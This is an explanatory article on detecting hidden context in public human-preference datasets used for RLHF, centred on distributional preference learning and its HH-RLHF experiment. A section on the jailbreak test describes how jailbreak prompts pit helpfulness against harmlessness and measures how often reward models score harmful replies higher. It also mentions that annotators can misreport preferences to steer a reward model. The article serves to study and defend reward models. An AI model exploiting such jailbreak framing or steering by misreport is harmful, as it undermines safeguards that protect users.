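# Detections of hidden context in public alignment preference datasets

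## What is hidden context, and which public datasets could reveal it?

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements of quality. Usually a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer collects many thousands of these choices in a dataset. A later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the chatbot to produce the kind of response that people picked. Several such datasets are public, and much of the research on aligning AI systems with what people want relies on them.

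Hidden context is anything that shapes preference judgements but is not available to the model that learns from them. A rater's choice between two texts also depends on who the rater is, what instructions they had and perhaps how tired they were, and the public datasets leave most of this out. Since 2023, researchers have run statistical tests on these datasets and reported hidden context in several. Raters with different values could produce such a result, but so could two batches of data with different instructions, or raters who would choose differently if asked again the next day. Each of these causes calls for a different response from the developer.

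### Comparisons, scores and the Bradley–Terry model

The basic record is a pairwise comparison, which contains two responses to one prompt and notes which one a rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts can change. The person preferred the second answer. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

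A reward model turns these records into numbers. It is typically a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Nobody supplies the scores. Training adjusts them until the picks that people actually made come out as probable as possible, and for that the developers need a rule that links scores to picks. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

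P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that raters will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, which is why comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

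The rule can fit real data well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the rule's curve with the picks of the people who rated Anthropic's models. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the curve very closely, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident. But a model that fits well can correctly predict that 73% of picks go to A without containing anything that explains the other 27%.

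### What counts as hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the judgements but is not an input to the reward model. In its formal model, the value of a response depends on the response itself, a, which is an input to the reward model, and on a variable z, which is not. For a fixed z, the rater always chooses the response with the higher value, and an exact tie counts as half a win for each. Because z varies from one judgement to the next, the observed probability of preferring one response to another is an average over the possible values of z.

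Hidden context can come from four sources. One is an unseen variable in the situation, such as the day of the week, if people judge differently on Mondays. Another is a mixture of objectives, as when a developer trains a reward model on pooled comparisons about helpfulness and harm without labeling which is which. A third is a diverse population, where the hidden variable z is the rater's identity. The last is noisy or irrational choice, where a person has a settled value for each response but a random error shifts it at the moment of choosing. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 1 between the settled values gives a 76% chance of choosing the better response, close to the 73% under the Bradley–Terry model.

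Under this definition, plain noise counts as hidden context. A single rater with stable tastes who sometimes chooses by mistake produces it, and so does a dataset that fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, since any percentage other than 0, 100 or an exact tie requires some z. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept this and write that preference learning nearly always involves hidden context. A test that detects hidden context therefore hasn't necessarily found rater types, which are groups of raters who share a lasting preference that differs from other raters' preferences. It also hasn't necessarily found anything new, because it may have picked up a known split, which is a division that the dataset's makers built in, such as separate instructions for two halves of the data.

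The broad definition suits the aim of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which was to work out how hidden context of any origin affects a reward model. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often, on average, they beat the others. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For example, with invented numbers, if 80% of users lost 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gained 10, the average user would gain 1.2 units. But 80% of comparisons would favour leaving the grant out, so the trained chatbot would mention it less.

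Noise doesn't always do this kind of damage. The same paper shows that if the hidden part of the value varies independently and in the same way for every response, the reward model still ranks responses by their average value. So whether the variation matters depends on its source. The paper also proves that when the context stays hidden, no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, however many it has.

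### What the public datasets record

Whether anyone can trace hidden context to its source depends on what information a dataset's makers kept. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for helpful and harmless), Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the red-teaming task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers deliberately let workers follow their own intuitions about what words like "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At an early stage, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so one person's tastes could strongly influence the dataset. The public files contain the conversations and choices but nothing that identifies the workers.

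*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an OpenAI project in which hired labelers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. According to the notes to the data release, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), each of the 64,832 comparisons has a worker code and a batch label. Most comparisons went to only one labeler, but between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool that the researchers used to check agreement.

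Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* by collecting four responses to each of about 64,000 instructions from a pool of 17 models. OpenAI's GPT-4, not people, scored every response from 1 to 5 separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Any "users" that later work finds in these data are therefore constructed users, whom researchers invented by assigning labels according to a rule. For instance, one "user" might always prefer the response with the higher honesty score.

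MultiPref and HelpSteer2 both collected several human judgements of the same material. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by four people from a pool of 227. Two of the four were experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used about 1,000 annotators in the United States, who rated responses one at a time. Up to five people rated each response, but the dataset kept only the three who agreed most. It also dropped any response whose remaining helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart on the five-point scale, about 10% of the samples. This filtering is reasonable if disagreement is error, but it removes much of the data needed to find hidden context. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later released the individual annotations for both datasets,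 including the high-disagreement samples missing from the usual HelpSteer2 release.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the ratings of 1,500 participants to their social background and stated preferences, and includes samples that mirror the census in Britain and the United States. The participants wrote their own prompts and scored the replies, so two people seldom judged the same text. In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful a fixed set of prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched both datasets for people who had judged the same thing more than once. They chose these two because in more widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output again. They found repeats of identical prompts and replies in PRISM, but only similar prompts in PluriHarms.

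In the table, "codes" are anonymous identifiers that let a researcher group one person's judgements without learning a name.

| Dataset | Who judged | Rater identities public? | Several raters per item? | Same rater, same item twice? | Known split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | No | No | None known | Helpfulness and red-teaming instructions |
| Reddit summary comparisons | Hired labelers | Yes, as codes | Only in a shared pool | None known | None in the instructions; batches are marked |
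| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Not applicable | No | None known | Four aspects with separate scores |
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | Yes, as codes | Yes, four | None known | Experts and ordinary crowdworkers |
| HelpSteer2 | US annotators | No, only separate scores | Yes, three to five in the full release | None known | None known |
| PRISM | Participants with recorded backgrounds | Yes, as codes with profiles | Rarely | Yes, in some cases | Open, values and controversy conversations |
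| PluriHarms | Annotators with recorded traits | Yes, as codes with traits | Yes, about 100 | No | None known |

Two more public datasets could reveal hidden context. Community Alignment has comparisons from people in five countries, and DICES has safety ratings of chatbot conversations from raters of varied backgrounds. Both include rater IDs, and both have at least some items that several people judged.

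### Four grades of evidence

A dataset's columns matter because different causes can produce the same choices. Suppose 73% of raters chose response A over response B. All the raters might have the same tastes, with a score gap of 1 between the responses, so that each has a 73% chance of choosing A on any given occasion. Or 73% of them might choose A every time and the other 27% choose B every time. A file of choices without rater IDs looks identical in the two cases. The rate of agreement is also the same, since two raters drawn at random agree 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A researcher can tell the two cases apart only by asking the same rater about the same pair again. She repeats her earlier answer 61% of the time if tastes are shared and choices are noisy, and every time if there are two fixed camps.

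The weakest grade of evidence is *unexplained variation*, which is variation in people's judgments that a statistical model cannot explain from the visible text. The main method, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Explained variance, or r², is the share of the variation in these scores that the text accounts for. Researchers read a low r² as a sign of hidden context, but noise, a known split and rater types can all lower it. DPL needs only the comparisons, so it can run on every dataset in the table.

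*Disagreement on an item* is somewhat better evidence of hidden context, because it cannot come from judges having seen different texts. But noise can also cause a lot of disagreement. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which they called poor. Two judges with the same tastes would agree about as often, 62.5% of the time, if each chose the better response three times in four.

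If a dataset includes rater IDs, a researcher can measure the *gain from knowing the rater* by predicting held-out choices twice, once from the text alone and once with the rater's ID or background added. Pure noise produces no gain, because an error on one item doesn't help predict the next. A gain means that a person's choices follow a pattern, but the pattern need not reflect a preference. For example, a labeler who always clicks the left-hand response is easy to predict. A labeler who worked only on the red-teaming half of a dataset is also easy to predict, but there the "rater type" reflects a known split in the data. Where people give scores instead of choosing between responses, some of the gain may also come from how each person uses the scale.

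The strongest grade is *differences that persist on retest*. Test–retest consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions. Persistent disagreement is the difference between raters that would remain if each answered the same question again, so it excludes noise by definition. It does not show what the raters disagree about. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and the two will keep disagreeing even though each is consistent. If that is the cause, the remedy is to rewrite the instructions, whereas a real difference in values might call for a model that adapts to the user.

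To measure persistent disagreement directly, a dataset needs several people to judge the same item, and the same people to judge it again. None of the seven datasets in the table has much of both. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and PluriHarms have items judged by several people but no repeat judgments. PRISM has some repeat judgments, but very few of its items were judged by more than one person.

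## What did distributional preference learning find in HH-RLHF?

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who devised distributional preference learning (DPL), tested it on HH-RLHF because its workers judged some replies on helpfulness and others on harmfulness. When they trained DPL models on both kinds of comparison together, the text explained a much smaller share of the variation in scores than when they trained on either kind alone. But before training, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons, because a model could otherwise tell from the prompt which instructions the worker had followed.

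### From one score to a distribution

DPL gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The distribution's width represents how much the response's value varies with hidden context, such as who the rater is. The width should not reflect a shortage of training data, so a response that half the raters love and half hate should keep a wide distribution even with unlimited comparisons.

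The *mean-and-variance* model has two outputs for each response, a mean and a variance, and treats the score as normally distributed. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is the chance that a random score from A's distribution exceeds a random score from B's:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B) )

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. If the rater chose A, the loss, which is the penalty training is meant to reduce, is −log of this probability.

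Suppose A has a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0. If both variances are 0.08, the model predicts that A will win 99.4% of the time; if both are 0.6, it predicts 82%. The loss when A wins is small in both cases (0.01 and 0.20), but when B wins it is 5.1 with the small variances and 1.7 with the large ones. If B wins one in five such comparisons, the larger variances give the lower average loss, 0.50 against 1.02. If B wins one in a hundred, the smaller variances give the lower loss, 0.06 against 0.21. Training can therefore widen the distributions of responses whose comparisons are hard to predict.

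The *categorical* model drops the assumption that scores are normally distributed. It outputs the probabilities of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. The predicted chance that A wins is the probability that A's score is higher than B's, plus half the probability of a tie, and the loss is again −log of the result. This model can represent divided opinion. A divisive response might have half its probability at 0 and half at 1, while a response that everyone finds middling would have the same mean but all its probability near 0.5. To keep training stable, Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a small bonus for spread-out distributions, which increases this model's variances.

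Neither model tracks individual raters, and both treat the scores of A and B as independent draws even though one rater judges both responses. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, criticise DPL because it cannot represent how one annotator's hidden context carries over from one judgement to the next. They do not think this matters for spotting a risky chatbot response, where the spread of scores for that one response is enough. But it does mean that a DPL model cannot sort raters into groups.

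A second weakness is that a single pair cannot separate the mean from the variance. The 82% in the example would also result from two responses that each have a variance of 0.08 and whose means are only 0.37 apart. Those responses would be nearly as good as each other, whereas the ones in the example are divisive. Comparing the same response with several rivals would help to tell these cases apart, but a reply in HH-RLHF normally appears in only one comparison, so the model has to generalise across similar texts. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) formally describes this ambiguity in mean-and-variance models. It proposes collecting two extra yes-or-no labels for each response, recording whether its value exceeds a lower and a higher threshold.

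### Explained variance

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted a familiar statistic from regression, the coefficient of determination:

r² = Var[mean score] / (Var[mean score] + average variance)

Var[mean score] measures how much the mean scores differ between responses, which is the variation explained by the text. The average variance measures how widely scores for the same response spread around their mean, which is the variation the text doesn't explain. The ratio r² lies between 0 and 1, and Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret 1 − r² as the proportion of the variance that hidden context causes.

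If three responses have mean scores of −1, 0 and 1, the variance of these means is 2/3, or about 0.67. If each response has a variance of 0.08, r² is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.08) = 0.89. If each has a variance of 0.6, r² is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.6) = 0.53.

The value of r² also depends on how much the mean scores differ between responses. If the means were −2, 0 and 2 and the variances stayed at 0.6, r² would be 0.82, although the hidden part of the scores would be as large as before. A dataset of responses that are all about equally good will therefore have a lower r² than one that mixes excellent and terrible responses, even if the raters are equally consistent in both.

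In chatbot data, the two responses in a comparison share a prompt, and the loss of the mean-and-variance model depends on their means only through the difference between them. Suppose two prompts each have responses with means of 0 and 1, and every variance is 0.25. Then r² is 0.5. Adding 2 to both means for the second prompt leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged but raises r² to 0.83. If r² covers all the prompts together, as the formula implies, it depends partly on score levels that the comparisons never determine. A single r² value is therefore hard to interpret, and a difference between two values is more informative when the models and prompts are alike.

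### A test with a hidden coin flip

Before turning to chatbots, Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on an artificial problem where they knew the hidden context. Each option is a number, a, between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth a. An option of 0.8 or more is worth either 2a or nothing, depending on a coin flip hidden from the model. Every option is therefore worth a on average, so the best option on average is 1.

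An ordinary reward model got this wrong, with scores that rose up to 0.8 and then dropped sharply. Both DPL models correctly had wide distributions above 0.8 and narrow ones below it. Hadfield-Menell (2023) says in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about the method, that the categorical model divided its probability fairly evenly between the highest and lowest scores, which is close to the truth.

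The ordinary model failed because it learned how often each option wins but not by how much. An option just below 0.8 beats about 90% of randomly chosen other options. Option 1 beats almost everything when the coin lands heads and almost nothing when it lands tails, so it wins 55% of the time, the same as option 0.45.

### Why ordinary preference learning counts wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues' Borda count theorem states that any reward model trained under the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate against the other responses, whatever the hidden context is. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate, so a response with a higher actual win rate must get a higher score.

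*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as an idealised limit, because a real model learns from a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalise across prompts. In practice, the theorem gives the direction in which training pushes the model.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. If a colour gets one win each time a person ranks it above another, red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. The blue supporters could change the result by pretending to like green more than red. Red would then drop to 4 wins, green would rise to 5, and blue would come first with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have the same incentive to misreport their preferences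 to steer a reward model.

A response's win count also depends on which other responses it is compared with. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and note that similar results hold for RLHF. One of their examples has two equally common types of user and three responses, of which the second has the highest average value. If the third response makes up 2% of the responses in the data, the trained chatbot favours the second. At 4%, it favours the first, even though the users' preferences are the same. Collecting more data would not correct this.

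How much users can lose depends on how sharply their choices reflect their values. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, whose sharpness is set by a parameter β. It defines distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method achieves in the worst case. If each user contributes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. At β = 5, where a user picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time, this limit is about 2.5, so users might get only 40% of the achievable value. For RLHF the distortion is at least about β when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β if the chatbot must also stay close to its pretrained version, as is normal practice. These are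 worst cases, and a typical dataset may be far from them. But a developer who sees only a single score for each response can't tell which case applies, and DPL is supposed to provide that information.

### The HH-RLHF experiment

For the test on real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They replaced the final layer with one that had one output for an ordinary reward model, two for the mean-and-variance model, or ten for the categorical model. They trained each type on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, and the two combined. Training took two passes through the data for a single kind of comparison and one pass for the combined set, so all the models had about the same amount of training.

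The r² values were as follows.

| Training data | Mean-and-variance DPL | Categorical DPL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Under both models, r² is lowest for the combined data, as expected if DPL can detect the mixture of objectives. In the mean-and-variance model, the text leaves 11% of the variation unexplained for helpfulness, 23% for harmlessness and 47% for the two combined. The three values in each column come from the same model type, so comparing them is reasonably fair.

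The absolute values of r² mean much less. The table gives 0.53 both for a mixture of two objectives and for harmlessness alone, so a developer who had only that number could not tell whether the data contained a hidden split. The categorical values are all lower, probably in part because training rewards spread-out distributions. The entries also have no error bars, so the table doesn't show how much r² would vary between training runs.

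The relabeling limits the result more seriously. Siththaranjan and colleagues began with the original labels and found that most prompts in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF were innocent questions or requests, while most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained on the combined data learned to recognise the type of prompt and score the replies accordingly, so they could infer the objective from the text even though the data had no column for it.

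To hide the objective properly, they had GPT-3.5 judge a random half of the comparisons by the opposite objective, using prompts based on the instructions Anthropic had given its workers. As a result, responses to an innocent question might be labeled for harmlessness, and responses to a provocation for helpfulness. As a check, they also had GPT-3.5 judge comparisons by the same objective as the human workers, and the two agreed 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its workers.

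The low r² for the combined data therefore describes a modified HH-RLHF, in which Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately hid a known split. They did not report r² for the original labels. Given their account of what the first models learned, it might have been much closer to the single-objective values. The experiment validates DPL, since r² fell when the researchers introduced hidden context, but it reveals nothing about HH-RLHF that its makers had not already documented.

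Relabeling also meant that, for each type of prompt, people labeled for one objective and GPT-3.5 for the other. On the innocent questions, for instance, the helpfulness labels came from people and the harmlessness labels came from GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 has habits of judgement that people do not share, these would also lower r², and the experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of the objective.

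The remaining 11% and 23% of variation in the single-objective data is unexplained. Careless clicks, similar replies and different readings of "helpful" could contribute, but without worker codes nobody can tell whether different types of rater do too. *MixDPO* (2026) puts the number of workers behind HH-RLHF at about 115. It uses the dataset as a comparatively uniform control for datasets with more varied raters, because helpfulness and harmlessness cover a narrow range of values and because information about the workers is missing.

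### The jailbreak test

Siththaranjan and colleagues also asked whether DPL could make a reward model safer. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a chatbot into giving a harmful response it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness, so a reward model trained on a mixture of the two may give a high score to a response that is both helpful and harmful.

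They took the jailbreak prompts that Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt published in 2023, along with the responses of ChatGPT and Claude. They kept the prompts for which one chatbot responded safely and the other did not, which gave 187 pairs of responses. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher than the safe one. To check that a model was still useful, they measured how often it agreed with the human choices in the helpfulness test set of HH-RLHF.

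| Reward model and its training data | Helpfulness accuracy | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, helpfulness data | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Standard model, harmlessness data | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Standard model, combined data | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, combined data | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| The same model with risk-averse scoring | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Categorical DPL, combined data | 66.2% | 32.1% |
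| The same model with risk-averse scoring | 66.2% | 13.4% |

The model trained only on harmlessness almost never scored the harmful response higher, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher more than half the time. The standard model trained on both fell in between. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute its 25% jailbreak rate to the Borda count, under which a harmful response that wins enough comparisons on helpfulness can score higher overall.

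Risk-averse scoring ranks responses by a low point in their score distributions instead of by the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01 quantile, the score that a random draw exceeds 99% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. For example, a harmful response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 0.01 quantile of −1.33, while a safe response with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a 0.01 quantile of −0.20. The safe response therefore ranks higher, even though its mean is lower.

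This pattern appeared with a prompt that asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. One response refused and the other wrote the article. The standard model scored the article higher. The mean-and-variance model also gave the article a higher mean, but with a larger variance, so the refusal scored higher at the low quantile.

Across all 187 pairs, risk-averse scoring cut the categorical model's jailbreak rate from 32.1% (60 pairs) to 13.4% (25 pairs), with no loss of helpfulness accuracy. That drop somewhat overstates DPL's benefit, because both DPL models did worse than the standard model when they ranked responses by their means. The standard model's count was 47 pairs, so the categorical model improved on it by 22. Risk-averse scoring cut the mean-and-variance model's count from 57 pairs to 38, 9 fewer than the standard model, but cost it two points of accuracy.

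The fall in the jailbreak rate is better evidence than r² that the variances contain useful information, because it shows that they were larger for harmful responses. If the variances had reflected only random noise, ranking by a low quantile would not be expected to favour the safe responses. However, the test covers only scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these reward models and then try to jailbreak it. The combined models also learned from the relabeled data, and there are no jailbreak rates for models trained on the original labels.

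### Has anyone repeated it?

Siththaranjan and colleagues first posted these results in December 2023, revised them in April 2024 and presented them that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Llama 2 is now several generations old, and a newer model might extract more from the text and so leave less unexplained. No published study appears to have measured r² on HH-RLHF again, with the original labels or with a newer base model.

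The closest thing to a replication is by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, who used the same jailbreak test to evaluate their own method. They varied the final layer of a trained Llama 2 7B reward model to produce a set of reward models, keeping the variants that satisfied different combinations of the raters' choices. Averaged over the set, the jailbreak rate was 17.6% and helpfulness accuracy was 66.1%. When they scored each response by the 10th percentile of the set, the jailbreak rate was 15.0%. This suggests that more than one method can recover the conflict between the two objectives, and that the benefit does not depend on DPL's particular assumptions. But the figures they report for the standard and DPL models match the originals to the last digit, so those figures do not independently confirm the original measurements.

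Researchers have also applied DPL to other datasets. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues used both DPL models as baselines on an artificial dataset about pets and on constructed users in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues trained mean-and-variance models on data with several human judgements per pair, so they could compare the predicted spread with real disagreement.

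Hadfield-Menell, one of the three researchers behind DPL, described detecting hidden context as its main use. He sees high variance in the scores as a reason for developers to look at their data more carefully and perhaps record more of the missing context.

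## Does the HH-RLHF finding show different types of rater?

The HH-RLHF finding does not show different types of rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran the experiment as a check against a known answer. Anthropic had told workers on one task to choose the more helpful reply and workers on the other to choose the more harmful one, and r² fell when the researchers pooled both kinds of judgement. Pooling would also have lowered r² if one worker had labeled everything, following the helpfulness instructions for one batch and the harmfulness instructions for the other.

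The workers who labelled HH-RLHF may still have had lasting differences in taste, but r² can't show whether they did because too many other things affect it. Even a better statistic would face a more serious problem, because the public files hold only one anonymous choice for each pair of replies.

### What the prompts give away

The raters' instructions are technically hidden context in HH-RLHF, because the reward model never receives them. But they can usually be inferred from the prompts, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues had to relabel half the data.

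Bai and colleagues measured how easily a model can tell helpfulness prompts from red-teaming prompts. They recorded a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, on helpfulness prompts, and then scored new prompts by their distance from that pattern. Without any red-teaming prompts to learn from, the best version scored a random red-teaming prompt as further from the pattern than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten examples of harmful prompts, the figure rose to 94%. Bai and colleagues suspected that a reward model trained on both kinds of comparison first classifies the prompt and then scores the replies by the standard for that kind of prompt.

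Larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. Bai and colleagues suggested this after giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight in training. A model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost only 1.5%. If they are right, a larger model trained on the original labels would leave less variation unexplained, and r² would rise even though the workers and their choices were the same.

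The text could also identify the rater. In HH-RLHF, the worker who judged the replies also wrote the human side of the conversation, so the prompts reflect each worker's favourite topics and writing habits. Because so few people wrote most of the early data, a strong model might learn to recognise some of them and score replies to suit their tastes. Such a model would have a high r² even if the workers disagreed sharply with one another. Neither a high nor a low r² is therefore evidence about whether there are different types of rater.

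### Why r² has no fixed scale

A developer could not use a single r² cut-off to detect a mixture, because r² was 0.53 both with and without one. A separate cut-off for each model type would not work either, since r² also depends on how much the replies differ in quality.

Bai and colleagues collected their data in three stages, and their final reward model predicted workers' choices less accurately with each stage. It predicted 74% of choices between replies from the first chatbot, 70% when an earlier reward model had already picked the best of several candidate replies, and 67% when the replies came from chatbots trained with RLHF. They attributed the drop to good replies being harder to tell apart. If the replies in a dataset improve in this way, r² will tend to fall even if every worker's tastes stay the same.

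The r² values are also hard to reconcile with how well the reward models predicted choices. Suppose that mean scores follow a normal distribution, that every reply has the same variance, and that the two replies in a pair differ as much as any two replies in the dataset. Then r² determines how often the reply with the higher mean should win:

share of wins = 1/2 + arcsin(√r²) / π

The mean-and-variance r² of 0.89 for helpfulness implies 89% agreement with the workers' choices. But the standard reward model trained on the helpfulness comparisons matched those choices only 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to an r² of about 0.42. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not report this accuracy for a DPL model trained on helpfulness alone, but the standard and mean-and-variance models were almost equally accurate on the combined data, so the gap between 89% and 72.6% is probably real.

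Part of the explanation may be that the two replies in a pair answer the same prompt. The variation in mean scores has two parts. One is the variation between replies to the same prompt, W. The other is the variation between prompts in their average score, B. With both parts written out, the formula becomes:

r² = (W + B) / (W + B + average variance)

The comparisons directly constrain W but not B, because workers only choose between replies to the same prompt. In the earlier example with two prompts, W is 0.25 throughout, and raising both scores on the second prompt by 2 increases B from 0 to 1, which raises r² from 0.50 to 0.83. Raising them by 10 would bring r² to 0.99 without changing any of the model's predictions.

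The published calculation looks vulnerable to this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues define r² over all the alternatives in the dataset, and their appendix treats each alternative as a prompt together with a reply, so the formula pools all prompts. They do not mention centring the scores by subtracting each prompt's average before calculating the variance, but checking their public code would settle whether they did. For scores learned from comparisons, Liu and colleagues recommend either imposing a constraint that fixes the scores' level or interpreting only rankings and differences. Centring by prompt would be one such constraint, and in the example it gives 0.50 whatever the shift.

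Score levels are unlikely to be the full explanation, however. To turn an r² of 0.42 into 0.89, the variation between prompts would have to be many times larger than the variation between replies to the same prompt. Overconfident models or a few extreme scores may also have contributed. None of these explanations gives a particular reason for r² to fall when the two kinds of comparison are pooled, so DPL probably did detect the mixture. But the size of the fall, from 0.89 or 0.77 to 0.53, doesn't measure how much hidden context the mixture added.

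The categorical model's r² depends on how its ten scores are spaced, which the comparisons can't test. The model's loss depends only on which of two scores is higher, not on how much higher, so the even spacing is a convention. For example, a simpler version could have three possible scores, 0, 0.5 and 1. If reply A has half its probability on the lowest score and half on the middle one, and reply B has all its probability on the highest, r² for the two replies is 0.82. If the middle score were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the model would make the same predictions and have the same loss, but r² would be 0.43.

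### No null distribution

To tell whether a fall in r² is larger than chance would produce, a researcher needs a null distribution, the range of values that would appear if there were no hidden split. Siththaranjan and colleagues reported neither a null distribution nor error bars for r². Both types of DPL model ranked the three datasets in the same order, which is somewhat reassuring, but they used the same data and base model.

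A null distribution would also help account for differences in training. Only the single-objective models were trained on their data twice, and a model can start to memorise individual choices on a second pass, which would make it more confident and raise its r². The paper does not report whether the replies used to calculate r² were also in the training data. If they were, memorisation could explain some of the gap in r² between the single-objective models and the combined ones.

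One useful control would be to replace half of the human helpfulness labels with GPT-3.5's helpfulness labels and measure r² again. Any fall would come from mixing two labelers, because the objective would be the same. GPT-3.5 had already judged some comparisons by the original objective, so this would have taken little extra work. Another control would be to flip the labels of randomly chosen comparisons until the model's accuracy fell as far as it did on the combined data. If r² also fell as far as it did on the combined data, it could not distinguish a mixture of objectives from careless labeling.

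### What an anonymous choice can reveal

Better controls would still not settle whether there are different types of rater. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out exactly what anonymous choices can and cannot determine, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model or any other scoring rule.

In their model, each rater has a stable type, which can include values, habits and ways of reading the instructions. Given two replies, A and B, the rater prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference. Having no strict preference covers ties, refusals and replies that the rater finds impossible to compare. When a form allows only A or B, they assume that a rater with no strict preference is equally likely to pick either.

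Three quantities describe each pair. The overall lean towards A is the share of choices for A minus the share for B. Persistent disagreement is the variance between raters in their average lean. The third quantity is the share of answers in which the rater had no preference. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous choices determine the overall lean, but determine either of the other two only when the choices are unanimous.

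An even split between two options reveals little about the raters. In each of the cases below, half the choices go to A, so files of anonymous choices would look identical.

| Cause of the 50–50 split | Two different raters disagree | One rater disagrees with her earlier answer | Answers of "no preference", if the form allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater chooses at random between real but fleeting preferences | 50% | 50% | 0% |
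| Two fixed camps of equal size | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference and the form forces an answer | 50% | 50% | 100% |

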